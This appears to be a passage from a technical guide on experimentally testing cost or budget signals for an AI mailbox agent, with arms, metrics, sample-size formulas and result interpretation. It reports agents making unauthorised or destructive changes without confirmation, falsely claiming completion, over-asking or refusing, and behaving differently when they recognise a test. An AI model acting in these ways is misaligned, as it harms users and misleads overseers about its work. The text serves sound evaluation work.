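A developer who adds a cost signal and sees the bill fall can't tell why it fell. The agent may have responded to the cost figure, a hard cap may have cut it off, or any extra sentence in the prompt might have had the same effect. She can separate these explanations by running the same tasks under several conditions, called arms, that differ in one respect at a time.

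### Six arms and what they compare

Suppose the mailbox agent usually makes about 50 calls and the developer is considering a budget of 40.

| Arm | Text about cost | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Neutral sentence | None |
| Signal only | Count of calls left, from 40 | None |
| Cap only | Neutral sentence | 40 calls |
| Signal and cap | Count of calls left, from 40 | 40 calls |
| Advice and cap | "Avoid unnecessary calls" | 40 calls |
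| False display | Count of calls left, from 20 | 40 calls |

The neutral sentence is a placebo, as it was for Nabi and colleagues. If the signal appears on every turn, a neutral sentence should too.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Signal only and no signal | Do agents respond to a number that nothing enforces? |
| Cap only and no signal | How much success does the limit cost? |
| Signal and cap, and cap only | Does it help to tell agents about a real limit? |
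| Signal and cap, and advice and cap | Does the number add anything to the advice? |
| False display, and signal and cap | Do agents plan by the number they see? |

The advice arm is needed because a display can give advice as well as numbers, as the Budget Tracker did with its guidelines and count. The false display arm is a controlled test of what Cognition did with Devin, where the model saw a much larger limit than the real one. A display that overstates the remaining budget can lead the agent to start a job that the harness then interrupts, so the developer should run this arm on a disposable copy of the mailbox.

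The first four arms also show whether the signal works differently under a cap. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, stating the budget raised the repair rate by 4.4 points with a cap and 2.9 points without one, so the cap made little difference to the effect of stating the budget.

### What to record

For every run, the developer should record:

- whether the task succeeded
- everything the run used, including the provider's bill, helpers' bills, elapsed time and questions to the user
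- unwanted changes, found by comparing the mailbox before and after
- broken rules, including skipped confirmations
- false claims of completion, found by comparing the agent's final message with what it actually changed
- unnecessary questions and refusals

Checking the full bill is essential because a partial count can fall while the total cost rises. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested tools that shorten the results a coding agent reads after each tool call. The most aggressive one removed 38.4% of the tokens in those results but raised the bill by 6.8%. Tool results accounted for only about 3% of the cost, and shortening them could lead agents to take extra turns, each of which resent the whole prompt.

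Weinberger and Hozez recommend judging such tools by cost per success, the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This is better than cost per run, but it can favour an agent that succeeds only at easy tasks. Nabi and colleagues' cap cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179, but the repair rate fell by 20 percentage points. The additional repairs made without the cap took about 47,000 tokens each, and the developer has to decide whether they are worth that many tokens.

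To find unwanted changes, *Agent-Diff* (2026) runs agents on copies of business software, compares the state before and after, and flags any change the task didn't call for. This can miss something the agent did and then reversed, so the harness should also log each change as it happens. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses such a log and defines the unwanted changes as

$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}),$$

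where $W$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains those the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains minor bookkeeping, such as marking a message as read after replying to it. In one task, four of the eleven models answered a customer's complaint as asked but also added a comment to an internal ticket. A check of the reply alone would have passed them.

The developer should decide what counts as authorised before seeing any results. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the share of runs with unauthorised changes halves if only changes visible to outsiders count. Three human reviewers also failed to reach a clear majority on 28 of 106 proposed changes.

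Testers need to record broken rules in every arm, including the one without a signal, because agents break some rules even when they get no signal, as they did in Ling and colleagues' tests.

Unless a test counts unnecessary questions, an agent can look safe just by always asking. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes least often but asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of the tasks with clear instructions.

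### Measuring spending and damage together

Suppose a developer finds in one test that a budget cuts the average run from ten calls to eight, and in another, on different tasks, that 2% of runs do damage. She can't tell whether the agent saved those two calls by dropping repeated searches or by dropping checks before deletions. If she measures calls and damage in the same runs, she can see whether the runs that saved calls were also the ones that did damage.

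No published experiment seems to have varied a cost signal and reported both spending and unwanted changes. Kovalenko and Redchych came close with EffectWorld, the simulated environment described earlier, but they varied the agent's training instead. One version had extra training examples in which the necessary tool was missing and the agent had to decline. These are the results for 547 shopping tasks:

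| | Basic training | With missing-tool examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Unnecessary calls per task | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Tokens written per task | 121 | 100 |
| Tasks with unrelated changes | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls | 24 | 42 |

The extra examples made the agent cheaper and halved the rate of unrelated changes. But the agent also more often paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation. A developer who tracked only spending and unrelated changes would have missed this.

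*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested how advice that contained no numbers affected both task success and damage. An instruction to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named cut GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its success rate also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. The comparison doesn't cover spending.

### How many tasks a test needs

Take the unconfirmed destructive calls in the shopping tasks: 24 after basic training, compared with 7 before it and 19 after training with effect labels. For rare events counted over equal numbers of tasks, a quick test is

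$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two counts. If there were no real difference, $z$ would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in 20.

| | 24 and 7 | 24 and 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per 100 tasks | 4.4 and 1.3 | 4.4 and 3.5 |
| $z$ | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Difference per 100 tasks | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.1 to 5.1 | −1.4 to 3.2 |

The difference between 24 and 7 is clear, but the difference between 24 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The labels may still have had an effect, because the interval includes both a large reduction and a small increase.

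To plan a test, the developer needs the number of tasks per arm:

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of tasks with a bad call in the two arms. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to one in 20, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

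| Fall to detect | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|
| 4.4% to 1.3% | about 450 |
| 4.4% to 2.2% | about 1,030 |
| 4.4% to 3.5% | about 7,300 |

With six arms, detecting the smallest of these falls would take about 44,000 runs. Testing tasks on which the fault is common takes far fewer. The ambiguous requests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had a violation rate of 38.8%, and detecting a fall to half that rate would take about 82 tasks per arm. But such a test doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary work.

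Using the same tasks in every arm also helps, because some tasks are harder than others for any agent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each task instead of comparing averages. If the results in two arms have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of tasks needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that people often halve the number twice by accident, because they apply this correction to a formula that already leaves out one arm's variance.

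For outcomes that are either good or bad, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that had the same outcome in both arms. The formula for $z$ still works if $a$ is the number of tasks that went wrong only in one arm and $b$ is the number that went wrong only in the other.

### Related calls and repeated runs

These calculations assume that bad calls are independent, but in the shop a model sometimes paid twice in the same task. If every affected task contained two bad calls, $z$ for counts of 24 and 7 would fall from 3.1 to 2.2. The developer should therefore count tasks with at least one bad call instead of counting bad calls.

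Similar tasks can also fail together. The trained models paid without asking on 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks, so more than half of those 24 calls came from one kind of task. Miller shows how to adjust the margin of error for groups of related questions, an adjustment that tripled the margin on one reading test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even the adjusted margin tends to be too small when there are only a few groups.

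An agent can also behave differently each time it attempts the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The developer should average the repeats for each task, because counting them as separate tasks would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

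If the developer trains the agent with the signal, she should repeat the training as well. Kovalenko and Redchych trained one version twice, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models made 16 and 53 unconfirmed destructive calls on the same tasks.

Each run should start from a fresh copy of the mailbox, and the order of tasks and arms should be random. In *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), some models hit a daily usage limit after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

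### Testing several budgets

A signal may help at one budget and do nothing at another, so the developer should test it with at least a tight, a medium and a generous budget. Nabi and colleagues first set token limits using a rule that left 7 of 11 trial tasks without enough tokens for a single attempt. They then set limits that allowed roughly one, two or four attempts, and agents repaired 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% of the programs in a small set, respectively.

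Testing more budgets also creates more chances of a misleading result. At the tightest limit, announcing the budget seemed to raise the repair rate by 7.4 points on those 18 programs. In a follow-up with 136 programs, it lowered the rate by 4.2 points compared with the neutral sentence. The developer should choose one main comparison beforehand and retest any other promising result on new tasks.

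Some runs would fail under any budget. Nabi and colleagues' second model repaired 11.1% of the programs without a cap and none with a cap, so its results couldn't show whether the announcement helped. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asks agents to build cheap substitutes for a language model, checks for this by removing the budget and rerunning the attempts it had cut off. Of 60 attempts, 48 had fallen clearly short of the original model's performance, and 47 still did after the reruns, so the budget was not the main obstacle.

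### Retesting after a model update

A new model may respond differently to the same signal, and a more capable one won't necessarily respond better. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how strong an agent was and how aware it was of its budget.

A retest should include a comparison where no difference is expected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must come from noise or faulty scoring. The method it adapts also included known changes that the test should detect. For the mailbox, the developer could remove the instruction to confirm deletions and check that the test registers more unconfirmed deletions.

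To conclude that an update changed nothing important, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Nabi and colleagues used a margin of 10 percentage points, and their result for the repair rate passed this check. The same margin would be useless for unconfirmed deletions that occur in 4% of tasks, since the rate could triple to 12% and still be within it.

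### When an agent may recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral sentence, which mentioned evaluations, may have changed the agents' behaviour. A better test would use several neutral sentences that don't mention testing, along with realistic mail. A false display can also reveal the test, because the agent can count its calls and notice that the harness still runs them after the display reaches zero.

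The developer can check whether agents respond differently to the cost signal when they know they are being tested by telling the agent in half the runs of every arm that it is being evaluated. If this changes the signal's effect, the results may not hold in ordinary use. The check can't detect agents that recognise the test without being told, so the developer should keep the same records after deployment and begin with actions the owner can reverse.

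### Reading the results

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The signal changes nothing, with or without a cap | The agent isn't using the number | Remove the display and rely on the cap |
| The signal helps no more than advice or a neutral sentence | The number adds nothing | Keep the simpler text |
| Spending rises towards the displayed budget | The agent treats the budget as permission to spend | Lower the figure or say that unused calls are welcome |
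| The agent stops early when the display is too low | The agent plans by the number it sees | Make sure the display is accurate |
| The counted cost falls but the full bill doesn't | The agent has moved the cost elsewhere | Measure and limit the full cost |
| Spending falls and unwanted changes rise | The agent is skipping useful checks | Exempt those checks and enforce them |
| Spending, success and unwanted changes all fall | The agent may simply be doing less | Compare damage per completed task |
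| Spending falls and false claims of completion rise | The agent is leaving work unfinished without saying so | Check the results and let the agent report partial work |
| Spending falls, and the interval for damage is wide | The test is too small to show that the signal is safe | Run more tasks, or tasks where damage is more common |
| Spending falls, success holds, and the test rules out any important rise in damage | The agent is probably economising | Deploy gradually and keep recording |
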